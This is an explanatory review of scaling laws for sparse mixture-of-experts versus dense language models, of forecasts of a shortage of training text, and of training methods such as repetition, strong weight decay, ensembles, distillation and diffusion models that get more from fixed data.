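|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 30.4/Nₐ^0.182 | 54.0/D^0.197 |
| 8 | 21.8/Nₐ^0.168 | 119.9/D^0.234 |
| 32 | 16.5/Nₐ^0.156 | 234.7/D^0.265 |

More experts therefore reduce the loss from limited model size at the scales studied, and g represents this reduction in the simple model. They also change the loss from limited text, which in the simple model does not change with the number of experts. With little text, this loss is higher for a model with 32 experts than for a dense model, but it falls faster for the 32-expert model as text is added.

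The amount of text needed therefore grows more slowly with compute for the sparse model (as C^0.37) than for the dense one (as C^0.48). The table below compares models with 32 experts and dense models. The first comparison uses the best configurations that Ludziejewski and colleagues list, and the others follow from their constants.

| Compute of the dense model (FLOP) | Tokens at equal compute | Compute saved at equal loss | Tokens at equal loss |
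|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.6 times as many | 2.8 times less | 1.8 times as many |
| 10²¹ | 2.0 times as many | 3.0 times less | 1.3 times as many |
| 10²² | 1.5 times as many | 3.3 times less | about the same |

At 10²⁰ FLOP, the sparse model needs much more text to match the dense model's loss, contrary to Nesov's rule. The rule holds at 10²² FLOP, although the compute multiplier is only about half of what he read from the other experiments. At equal compute, the increase in tokens is similar in both sets of experiments around 10²¹ FLOP, but with larger budgets it grows in Abnar and colleagues' experiments and shrinks in these.

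Differences in the models and training could explain some of this. Ludziejewski and colleagues used experts as wide as the original feed-forward network, while Abnar and colleagues also tried experts half as wide. Ludziejewski and colleagues' training method could also drop a token when an expert was full, which Abnar and colleagues' method avoided. The training text and dense baselines differed too. Ludziejewski and colleagues found that a dense model should be trained on only about 5 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 to 46 in the other experiments. Neither paper isolates the effect of these differences.

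### Using text to save memory

Memory often limits how many parameters a developer can store. Ludziejewski and colleagues compared a dense model with sparse models that had the same total parameters (1.1 billion) and training compute. The sparse models had fewer active parameters, so they could train on more tokens, and they reached a lower loss.

Ludziejewski and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that a model with E experts, for E up to eight, beats a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on E times as many tokens. A dense model with 1.1 billion parameters might use 8 billion tokens, while a two-expert model of the same total size would use 16 billion and a four-expert model 32 billion. Sparsity requires more text in this case because the developer keeps the total parameter count fixed and cuts the number of active parameters. The researchers note that this plan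 depends on having a large dataset, and they leave open whether language data is effectively unlimited.

*Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resources?* (2025) compares mixture-of-experts and dense models under the added condition that both have the same amount of data. It reports results from training nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. With about a fifth of their parameters active, mixture-of-experts models did better than dense models of the same total size trained with the same compute. They had to process more tokens, but the extra tokens could come from repeating the same text.

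This level of sparsity, about 1:5, is far below the 1:32 in the Llama example, but the results are compatible because the limits on total parameters differ. Greater sparsity comes with a larger total when a developer can add parameters freely, but with fewer active parameters when the total is fixed. With a fixed total, the loss of active parameters at some point outweighs the benefit of the extra tokens.

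### A direct comparison on the same text

In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), the Ling team at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, tested sparse and dense models on the same text at a larger scale. The team calls the compute multiplier "efficiency leverage", which is the compute a dense model needs divided by the compute a mixture-of-experts model needs for the same performance.

The experiments covered more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. Leverage rose as the share of active experts fell and as the compute budget grew. Experts of intermediate size gave the best results.

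To check these predictions, the team trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model matched the dense one with less than one-seventh of the compute. This result is similar to the equal-loss comparison in the Llama example, since the sparse model used less compute but the same amount of text.

The test shows that a large saving in compute is possible on identical data, but it covers only models trained well past their compute-optimal length. The sparse model had nearly 1,200 tokens per active parameter and the dense one about 160, far more than either needed for the lowest loss at its budget. The test therefore does not show how much text is compute-optimal.

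The studies also differ on whether the multiplier grows with scale. It grows in the Ling team's law and, more slowly, in Ludziejewski and colleagues' law, but Abnar and colleagues saw no clear change in the benefit of sparsity across their budgets. If the multiplier does grow, a factor of 6 is too low for a model the size of Llama 3 405B. In the simple model, a larger g would mean greater savings at equal loss and a greater need for text at equal compute.

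### Equal loss does not always mean equal ability

The comparison with Llama relies on the assumption that two models with the same loss are equally good. On most tasks that Abnar and colleagues tested, including language understanding and world knowledge, models with the same loss did make similar numbers of mistakes, whatever their sparsity. On some reading comprehension tasks, however, sparser models did worse at the same loss. Abnar and colleagues suggest that these models may do too little computation per token when answering.

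They explored this idea by prompting Qwen1.5 models to write longer or shorter answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each additional word raised accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points for a mixture-of-experts model with 2.7 billion active parameters. The gain was 0.4 points for a dense model with 1.8 billion parameters and 0.6 points for one with 4 billion. Longer answers may therefore make up for some of the missing computation, although the experiment included only one sparse model.

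In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues varied the total parameters, the active parameters and the number of experts used per token at fixed compute. Performance on tasks that rely on memorized knowledge kept improving as total parameters grew. Performance on reasoning tasks was best at an intermediate number of training tokens per total parameter. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more compute per token reasoned better.

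As a model becomes sparser at the same loss, its training tokens per active parameter rise and its tokens per total parameter fall. Llama 3 405B had about 37 training tokens per parameter. The 1:32 model with the same loss would have about 220 per active parameter but only 7 or 8 per total parameter. If Nakamura and colleagues' results apply at this scale, it could match Llama on knowledge tasks and still do worse on reasoning. Closing that gap might take more active parameters, more text or both, so the 15 trillion tokens needed to reach Llama's loss may not be enough to match its ability.

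### What hardware costs change

When FLOP was the only resource counted, performance kept improving as models became sparser, throughout the range of these experiments. Sarkar and colleagues found the same pattern in August 2026, using models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. In their experiments, the sparsest model available was always the best.

Their law also includes the width of each expert. Their constants imply that a model with half of its parameters active should train on about 124 billion tokens at 10²¹ FLOP, if each expert is a quarter as wide as the usual feed-forward network. With one parameter in 32 active, the optimal number of tokens rises to about 280 billion. This roughly 2.3-fold increase is close to the one in Abnar and colleagues' curves, although it starts from a half-active model instead of a dense one.

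In the trained models, narrowing the experts to as little as a quarter of their usual width also reduced the loss from sparsity. At an eighth, the benefit levelled off or slightly reversed. The law predicts further gains there, so it is unreliable for experts this narrow.

The number of useful operations a computer cluster delivers depends on the model's design. A very sparse model must store many more parameters and send tokens between chips to reach the right experts, so the chips sit idle for longer. Sarkar and colleagues therefore combined their loss formula with a model of memory, communication and processing speed. For training runs with up to 18 billion active parameters, the average error in predicted chip utilization was below 15 percent.

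In one example, four machines with Nvidia B200 chips were available for five days. According to the loss formula alone, the best model for a budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP had 98.5 percent of its parameters inactive. But with more than 96 percent inactive, the machines could no longer carry out that many useful operations in five days. Given this limit, the best choice was a less sparse model, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest model could reach on the same machines.

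Hardware constraints can therefore reduce the need for text by favouring less sparse models, which need fewer tokens per active parameter, and by limiting how many tokens a very sparse model can process in the time available. The best level of sparsity depends on the cluster, so better connections between chips could make sparser models practical and increase the need for text again.

### How far the experiments are from frontier training

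The largest budget in Abnar and colleagues' experiments was 10²¹ FLOP. Training Llama 3 405B took about 36,000 times as much compute. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest training run, which is 500,000 times Abnar and colleagues' largest budget. The largest run that Ludziejewski and colleagues list trained a dense model with 1.1 billion parameters on 80 billion tokens and took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Even the Ling team's dense model, trained on a trillion tokens, took about a thousandth of the compute used for Llama 3 405B. Sarkar and colleagues tested their method on models with up to 250 billion total parameters, but fitted their law to much smaller ones.

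Small differences between the laws become large when they are extrapolated this far. At Llama's budget, a constant factor of 6 means that a 1:32 model should train on about 2.4 times as many tokens as a dense model, while Ludziejewski and colleagues' constants imply that it should train on about 40 percent fewer tokens than the dense model. Under their constants, the two models would need the same amount of text at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousand times the compute of their largest run.

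That extrapolation may be unreliable. For a dense model with Llama's compute budget, the same constants give an optimum of 1.3 trillion parameters and 4.6 trillion tokens, or between 3 and 4 tokens per parameter, which is about a tenth of the ratio Meta used. Extrapolating the rising trend in Abnar and colleagues' results is no more reliable, because the trend comes mostly from the falling ratio for dense models. If that ratio stays near 20, as in the Chinchilla experiments, and the ratio for 1:20 models stays between 100 and 140, 1:20 models would level off at five to seven times as many tokens per active parameter as dense models.

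## The argument that mixture-of-experts models run short of text (May 2025)

In *Slowdown After 2028*, LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov combined the high token ratios of sparse models with a forecast of computing power. He estimated that compute-optimal training of a very sparse model would take 400 trillion tokens in 2026 and about 1,400 trillion in 2028 or 2029, far more text than developers have. His figures rest on large extrapolations, but changing them within plausible limits usually moves the shortage by only a year or two. In 2026 he changed his view of how developers would respond, and now expects them to train a larger model with a few passes over the text, which makes the shortage much less damaging.

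### From computing power to tokens

Nesov began with the growth of training compute. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022. He expected OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 to 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, to be able to train a model using about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. If spending kept rising, a system costing $140 billion could train one using 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 or 2029.

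Nesov thought that after 2028, developers could not keep raising their spending unless AI had become a huge commercial success. Compute would then grow by about 1.4 times a year, the rate at which it gets cheaper, instead of 3.55 times. Another 2,000-fold increase like the one from 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050, with almost no new text to train on. He also doubted that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could make up for the shortage of text, since in May 2025 it was unclear whether this gave models new abilities or mostly brought out what they had already learned from text.

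He estimated the need for text as follows.

1. The best ratio for a dense model was about 20 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla. Meta's report on Llama 3 405B put it at about 40, at a budget of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nesov used 40.
2. He multiplied this by three for a 1:8 model and by six for a 1:32 model, the factors he took from Abnar and colleagues. The results are 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter.
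3. The number of training tokens is then D = √(rC/6). For r = 240 and C = 4 × 10²⁷, rC/6 is 1.6 × 10²⁹, and its square root is 4 × 10¹⁴, or 400 trillion.

| Tokens per active parameter (r) | Type of model | Tokens at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Tokens at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Dense, Chinchilla's ratio | 115 trillion | 408 trillion |
| 40 | Dense, Llama 3's ratio | 163 trillion | 577 trillion |
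| 120 | 1:8 | 283 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| 240 | 1:32 | 400 trillion | 1,414 trillion |

Nesov compared the 400 trillion tokens with the 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered text in Common Crawl up to 2023. The usable supply is smaller, and the estimate by Villalobos and colleagues implies that it is 60 trillion to 100 trillion unique tokens. In the 2026 column, even a dense model trained at the old ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would need more than that.

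Growth in compute therefore causes most of the shortage. Raising the ratio from 40 to 240 multiplies the text needed by 2.4, the same as a sixfold increase in compute. At Nesov's growth rate, compute rises sixfold in about 17 months, so sparsity brings the shortage forward by about that long.

### Repeating the text

Nesov's first remedy was to repeat the training text. He read experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues as showing that five passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text and that up to 15 remain somewhat useful. The developers of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout had reported training on 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens make 200 trillion, which he said would almost close the gap to 400 trillion.

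That is generous, because the need for text grows only with the square root of compute. At 240 tokens per active parameter, 200 trillion tokens are compute-optimal for 10²⁷ FLOP, which is a quarter of the budget he was considering. The plan works better at 1:8, where six passes over 46 trillion tokens supply almost all of the 280 trillion required.

For the budget of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, he considered 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens. With R* at 15, Muennighoff's formula for repeated text gives

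D' = 100 trillion × (1 + 15 × (1 − exp(−13/15))) ≈ 970 trillion.

A slightly higher value of R* raises the result to about 980 trillion. With either value, the 1,400 trillion tokens processed would be worth about 30 percent less than the same amount of new text. With the values of R* refitted by Lovelace and colleagues, the result ranges from 730 trillion to 1,100 trillion. All of these figures could be too high because the formula does not account for overfitting. Nesov thought the plan would probably not work very well and expected developers to use the compute for something else, such as training on video.

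In the comments, Nesov added that developers need not repeat all text equally. In one of Muennighoff's tests, training twice on the half of a dataset that most resembled Wikipedia gave better results than training once on the whole dataset. Nesov suspected that the poor text needed to supply a trillion-dollar training system might be less useful than a 60th pass over the best text. This would favour repeating the best text many times and using the rest a few times or not at all, but it does not increase the amount of good text.

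### How much each premise matters

#### The ratio for dense models

Nesov suggested that the ratio had risen from 20 to 40 because larger datasets contain poorer text on average, and that it might keep rising. The two figures are weak evidence of a trend because they come from different teams that used different text and training methods. Extending the corrected Chinchilla formula to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP gives a ratio that falls slowly, to about 14.

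A reader of Nesov's later work argued for a newer formula called Farseer, in which the best ratio rises with compute. Nesov replied that the Farseer experiments stop at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and that he expected the ratio to stay fairly stable, although he had no strong evidence for this. The reader then pointed out that the Chinchilla formula explains 99.17 percent of the variation in the Farseer runs but errs in a consistent direction at both ends of the range. Such errors can be negligible within the experiments but large at a budget ten million times higher.

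The number of tokens needed grows with the square root of the ratio, which reduces the effect of these disagreements. If Nesov's factor of six is right, a dense ratio of 14 implies about 840 trillion tokens at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and a dense ratio of 80 implies 2,000 trillion. Both are several times the supply.

#### The factor of six

The argument requires the factor of six to hold at 50 million times the compute of the largest runs it is based on. Ludziejewski and colleagues' results point toward a smaller factor at that scale, and if it fell to one, a sparse model would need only 577 trillion tokens, the same as a dense model.

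Multiplying 40 by six also combines two sets of experiments with different baselines. At the largest budget used by Abnar and colleagues, the best dense model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so their results imply about 130 for a 1:32 model. Getting to 240 requires assuming that whatever doubled the ratio for Llama 3 would also double it for a sparse model. That may be true if the cause is poorer text, but these experiments did not measure it. At a ratio of 130, the budget of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP requires about 1,040 trillion tokens.

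#### The arrival of the compute

In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) lowers his forecast for the largest models of 2026 to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a third of his earlier figure. He now assumes that a developer trains on older chips drawing about 300 megawatts, out of the 1 to 2 gigawatts it had at the end of 2025. The developer uses the remaining chips for other work, such as running finished models.

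He also assumes 1:8 sparsity for these models, because the machines that run them do not have enough fast memory for a compute-optimal 1:30 model. The two changes lower the text needed in 2026 from 400 trillion tokens to 160 trillion.

He changed his later dates much less. He expects 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a model in 2028 and 8 × 10²⁸ for one in 2029, so the 5 × 10²⁸ in the original argument still falls between them. These forecasts depend on data centres that companies have not yet built, but a developer with half the expected compute would still want about 70 percent as much text.

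#### Compute-optimal training

Many developers already train smaller models on more text than the compute-optimal ratio calls for, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gives the example of Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained with more compute than Llama 2 70B without making the model larger.

Sparse models can go much further in this direction. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, trained on 17 trillion tokens of web and synthetic text, or about 1,300 tokens per active parameter. At 240 tokens per active parameter, the same compute would have covered only 7.3 trillion tokens. Training this way would exhaust the supply of text sooner than Nesov's figures imply, but it is also the easiest practice to give up, because a developer that runs short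 can go back to larger models and accept that they cost more to run.

Making a model larger than the compute-optimal size saves more text but raises the loss. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of the increase. Both of its exponents are close to 0.36, so its size and data terms are about equal at the optimum. Training a model k times larger on k times fewer tokens leaves the compute unchanged, multiplies the data term by k^0.36 and divides the size term by the same factor.

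Suppose a developer has 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP but only 400 trillion tokens, the amount optimal for the smaller budget of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The larger budget needs 3.5 times as much text, and the shortage raises the sum of the two terms by about 10 percent. This is equivalent to dividing the compute by 1.7. The larger run would therefore have an effective compute advantage of about 7 times over the smaller one, instead of 12.5 times.

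The compute penalty grows quickly with the size of the shortage. If a developer has 25 times too little text and does not repeat any of it, the effect is equivalent to losing a factor of about 22 in compute. These figures assume that a formula fitted to small dense models also describes how huge sparse models perform away from the optimum.

### A larger model on the same text

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the strongest case for using a larger model in reply to a post in *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform*, written soon after the paper by Abnar and colleagues appeared. Nesov had argued that sparse models don't relieve a shortage of text, because a compute-optimal sparse model needs as many tokens as an equally good dense one.

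Greenblatt accepted this but pointed out that developers could use sparsity to train a much larger model on the same text. In his example, Meta would keep Llama 3 405B's 15 trillion tokens and about 400 billion active parameters but raise the total parameters to 8 trillion. He expected that this model could perform much better, although the higher training cost might force Meta to reduce the active parameters somewhat.

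Nesov answered that scarce text also changes which level of sparsity is best. When text is limited, the extra tokens needed to train a sparser model have to come from repeating the same text, which helps less than new text would. The best model therefore has more active parameters than it would with unlimited text, and this shift is largest for the sparsest models.

His example used the runs at 10²⁰ FLOP. If only 2 billion tokens existed, the best models at that budget would need 12 to 31 passes over them, depending on sparsity. From the shape of the loss curves, he guessed that a model with 90 to 95 percent of its experts inactive might then beat one with 98 percent inactive, whatever the number of active parameters and passes.

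Greenblatt did not see how the curves supported this, although he expected useful sparsity to have some limit. Nesov conceded that a model with 90 percent sparsity would still beat a dense one, which was enough to "broadly carry" Greenblatt's argument.

The curves come from runs on new text, so they can't be used to settle the remaining disagreement. If sparsity made each active parameter worth a fixed number of dense ones, a sparser model would do better at every combination of active parameters and passes over the text, and 98 percent sparsity would beat 90 percent even when text was scarce. For Nesov to be right, extra sparsity would have to help less when a model has many active parameters relative to its amount of text, or repetition would have to harm sparser models more, both of which are plausible.

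Memory is a more certain limit on Greenblatt's proposal. A 1:32 model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP on 400 trillion tokens would have about 21 trillion active parameters and 670 trillion in total. According to *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, the machines available in 2028 could run models with up to about 440 trillion parameters at a useful speed, and those available in 2029 could run models of up to 1,700 trillion. On those estimates, the model would be impractical in 2028 but feasible in 2029.

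The advice reverses if the total number of parameters is fixed. Nesov noted in 2026 that a model with more active parameters is better in that case and needs less text for a given amount of training compute, but costs more to train and run. He thought Chinese developers, who run their models on machines that hold about a trillion parameters, choose high sparsity because they lack the compute for more active parameters.

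### The 2026 revision

In 2026 Nesov proposed a new rule that combines repetition with a larger model. If a developer has 25 times less unique text than compute-optimal training requires, the rule is to make the model five times larger than the compute-optimal size and train it for five epochs. Both the increase in model size and the number of epochs equal the square root of the shortage.

He based the rule on a May 2026 paper that he did not name, with runs at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The paper is almost certainly *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* by Lovelace and colleagues, which matches his description in date, compute budgets and results. It does not contain the rule itself. The table compares the rule with the models that Lovelace and colleagues trained using strong weight decay. The comparison assumes that 20 tokens per parameter would be optimal with unlimited text.

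| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Shortage of text | Nesov's rule, for both size and epochs | Increase in model size | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 13 times | 3.6 | 2.2 times | 6 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 16 times | 4.0 | 2.7 times | 6 |
| 250 million | 10¹⁹ | 23 times | 4.8 | 3.5 times | 6 |
| 500 million | 10¹⁹ | 12 times | 3.4 | 2.9 times | 4 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 20 times | 4.5 | 5.0 times | 4 |

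The rule approximates these plans fairly well. But Lovelace and colleagues chose the plans with their own formula, so the table does not show that these splits are the best. The rule also fails with ordinary weight decay. In that setting, for 250 million tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOP, their formula gave a model about ten times larger than the compute-optimal size, trained for only two epochs. Under Nesov's rule, the number of epochs never falls as compute grows.

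For mild shortages, Chai and Xiong's results support more repetition than Nesov does. Their best plan for a fixed amount of text keeps training tokens per parameter between 16 and 24, close to the 25 that is best for new text, so model size and epochs each grow roughly as the square root of compute. With a fourfold shortage, the plan would therefore use three to four epochs and a model at most a quarter larger than usual. Once the loss stops improving under this plan, Chai and Xiong also expect larger models to bring further gains.

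Choosing between more epochs and a larger model makes little difference when the shortage is mild. Under Muennighoff's formula for repeated text, with the same exponents of 0.36, training for four epochs at the usual model size matches a run with unlimited text that uses about 7 percent less compute. Training a model twice as large for two epochs matches an unlimited-text run that uses about 17 percent less.

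#### A budget of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Nesov applied the rule to a budget of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which he associated with models of 2031 to 2033. At 240 tokens per active parameter, compute-optimal training would take about 4,500 trillion tokens and a model with 19 trillion active parameters (560 trillion total parameters). He thought developers might find 180 trillion unique tokens, about a twenty-fifth of the amount needed, if half of them came from sources other than text. The 90 trillion text tokens fall within the 60 trillion to 100 trillion that Epoch AI's estimate implies.

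The rule then gives a model with 93 trillion active parameters and 2,800 trillion in total, trained for five epochs. It would process 900 trillion tokens, and 6 × (93 × 10¹²) × (900 × 10¹²) gives the intended 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If repeated text were as useful as new text, the model would match a compute-optimal one trained with 2.4 times less compute. With Muennighoff's discount for repeated tokens, the factor is about 2.8, which is a large loss but far smaller than the factor of 22 for using the text only once.

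Nesov warned that the experiments were too small to be very convincing at this scale, since the budget is more than ten orders of magnitude larger than theirs. They also used only dense models. The plan both adds total parameters and repeats the text, so it would be less attractive if the unused experts made overfitting worse.

#### Year by year

*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* applies the rule to each year and assumes a fixed supply of 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. Nesov assumed 1:8 sparsity through 2027 and 1:30 from 2028, when he expected machines to have enough memory for the sparser models.

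| Year | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens wanted | Active parameters after the adjustment | Total parameters | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 160 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 1 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 350 trillion | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 900 trillion | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 2.1 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 1,800 trillion | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 2.9 |
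| 2030 | 10²⁹ | 2,000 trillion | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 3.1 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 3,000 trillion | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 3.9 |

In this version the shortage begins in 2027, a year later than in the original argument. No model before 2032 needs more than four epochs. The jump in 2028 comes partly from the change in sparsity, which doubles the assumed ratio from 120 to 240.

Nesov estimated that if text were unlimited, the 2028 model would have about 30 times the effective compute of the 2026 model, with a factor of 15 from more compute and a factor of 2 from greater sparsity. He guessed that the text shortage might reduce this to 20 times. The Chinchilla exponents suggest a somewhat smaller penalty, equivalent to losing about a fifth of the compute in 2028 and about half in 2031.

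These penalties depend on both the rule and the supply of tokens. If images, video and other material could not replace any text, only about 100 trillion of the 200 trillion tokens would count. The 2031 model would then face a 30-fold shortage, and under the rule it would train for 5.5 epochs and be 5.5 times larger than the compute-optimal size. By the same calculation, it would perform about as well as a model trained with a third of the compute and unlimited text.

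## Training methods that get more from fixed text (2025 to 2026)

Nesov's plan for a shortage of text is to train a larger model for a few more passes, using ordinary training methods. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, other methods allowed models to learn more from the same text when compute was plentiful. In the measured results, the best models did as well as ordinary ones trained on about two to four times as much text, and one public contest has reported gains of more than ten times. Gains of this size would postpone a shortage by one to three years if they held for the largest models. But the experiments were small, and the biggest gains took thousands of times more compute than a single compute-optimal pass over the text.

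### When text is the limit

When text is fixed and compute is plentiful, the better training method is the one that reaches the lower loss once more training stops helping, even if it learns slowly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) expect comparing methods this way to matter more as compute outgrows the supply of web text.

They gave every model the same 200 million tokens of web text from the DataComp-LM collection. Their baseline was the standard method, with weight decay at the usual 0.1 and the best learning rate, number of epochs and model size they could find. With too many epochs, the loss on held-out text began to rise. Larger models soon stopped helping, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss this method could reach was 3.75.

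### Stronger weight decay and larger models

Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the 150-million-parameter model, 1.6 for the 300-million-parameter model, and 3.2 for the two largest, which is about 30 times the usual 0.1. At the 300-million-parameter model's peak learning rate, a weight decay of 1.6 shrinks each parameter by about 0.5 percent per step, compared with 0.03 percent at 0.1.

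With these settings, every increase in model size lowered the loss, up to 1.4 billion parameters. That is 140 times the compute-optimal size for one pass over 200 million tokens. The results fitted the formula

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. A model of unlimited size would therefore reach a loss of 3.43. The standard method would need 2.29 times as much text to do as well. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had already achieved a gain of 2.09 times, so making a single model even larger would have added little.

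### Ensembles

Kim and colleagues built each ensemble by training several models on the same text, varying only the random starting parameters and the order of the passages. To predict a token, they averaged the models' scores for each candidate and turned the averages into probabilities.

Together, three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of such models was 3.34. One explanation, which Kim and colleagues take from earlier theoretical work, is that a text often contains several clues to the same answer. A single model tends to rely on one clue, but separately trained models may learn different ones, so their average uses more of the evidence.

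The best settings for the members fit this explanation. Models trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay did worse alone but better in a large ensemble, lowering the estimated limit from 3.34 to 3.27. Each member overfitted in its own way, and averaging cancelled some of their errors. With unlimited members of unlimited size, the estimate fell to 3.17.

### Distilling the ensemble into one model

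Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one. Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the output of a "teacher", can remove most of this compute. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models as the teacher. They had it generate text without a prompt, mixed that text with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture.

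The ensemble had a loss of 3.32 and the student 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best directly trained model of the student's size. The student kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

A single 300-million-parameter teacher also produced a better student of the same size, with a loss close to 3.43, even though the teacher had no information beyond the original text. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that treats the student as a hidden ensemble, since it combines what the teacher learned with what the student learns from its own random start. The real text had to stay in the mixture because models trained only on other models' output can get worse.

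The table compares these methods. The gains for the 300-million-parameter models and the loss of the five-model ensemble are interpolated using Kim and colleagues' fitted relation between the amount of text and loss.

| Method, with 200 million unique tokens | Loss | Text the standard method would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, best size and number of epochs | 3.75 | 1 time |
| Strong weight decay, 300 million parameters | 3.57 | 1.6 times |
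| Strong weight decay, unlimited size (extrapolated) | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| One 300-million-parameter student of eight models | 3.36 | 2.8 times |
| Eight models with 300 million parameters each | 3.32 | 3.1 times |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | about 3.26 | 3.75 times |
| Unlimited number and size (extrapolated) | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The headline figure of 5.17 is an estimate for infinite compute. The largest gain from models that Kim and colleagues actually trained was 3.75.

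#### Larger collections and practical tests

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. At its estimated limit, the combined method remained more than five times as data-efficient as the standard method. The loss fell at nearly the same rate for all three main methods as text increased, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24, so they expect the gain to persist in larger collections. The evidence is encouraging but fragile, because each curve is based on four amounts of text, and for ensembles each point is itself an extrapolation from other extrapolations.

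The team also found improvements on three simple tests of science and everyday knowledge, which it ran only at the end of the project so that the results could not influence its choices. The best ensemble beat the best standard model by 9 percent on average.

In another experiment, the team continued training Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The team counted this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. However, the single model used another group's training settings, while the ensemble used smaller batches, which had already raised scores by about 4 points. Much of the gain may therefore come from better settings. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute*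 omits the 17.5-fold figure.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage instead of always predicting the next token. The common "masked" version trains as follows.

1. The training program picks a random share r between 0 and 1 for each passage.
2. It hides each token with probability r by replacing it with a special mask token.
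3. The model predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides.
4. The program computes the loss on the hidden tokens only and divides it by r, so that lightly and heavily masked passages count equally.

To write, the model starts with a fully masked passage and fills it in over several rounds.

A next-token model makes the same predictions in every epoch. In "Thanks for all the fish", it always predicts "fish" from the four words before it, and after enough epochs it can memorize the answer. A diffusion model predicts whichever words are masked, which might be "fish" and "all" in one epoch and "Thanks" in the next. A passage of L tokens has only L beginnings but can be masked in 2^L ways, which is 32 for five tokens. In a passage of 2,000 tokens, the same pattern will practically never recur. The model therefore has somewhat different predictions to make in each epoch and takes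 much longer to memorize the passage.

#### The case for diffusion

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* compares 100 diffusion models with 100 next-token ("autoregressive") models, trained on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens. At the compute-optimal size for 100 million tokens, the diffusion model was far worse after one epoch, with a loss of 10.65 against 7.07. With more epochs, diffusion overtook next-token training. The best diffusion model reached a loss of 3.55 after 500 epochs, while the best next-token model reached 3.71 after 50. For diffusion models, repeated text remained almost as good as new text for about 100 epochs, compared with about four for next-token models. R*, which measures how slowly repeated text loses value in Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, was about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for next-token models.

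The team then trained a diffusion model with 2.3 billion parameters on 500 million unique tokens for 130 epochs. It beat the best next-token model on seven of nine tests. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it scored 79 percent, compared with 68 percent for the next-token model.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same reversal with larger models and more text. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 96 billion tokens in total, varying the number of unique tokens from 0.5 billion to 96 billion. A diffusion model with 0.5 billion unique tokens matched a next-token model with 1.5 billion, so they conclude that diffusion gets at least three times as much from the same text. They also trained a diffusion model and a next-token model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens, nearly all of them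 Python code. The diffusion model overtook the next-token model early in training on one pair of programming tests, but only near the end on another pair.

#### What diffusion costs

Ni and colleagues estimate that diffusion models need more than 100 times as much training compute as next-token models to reach their best results. Generating text can also take 16 to 4,700 times as much computation, depending on its length, although chips can do much of this work in parallel.

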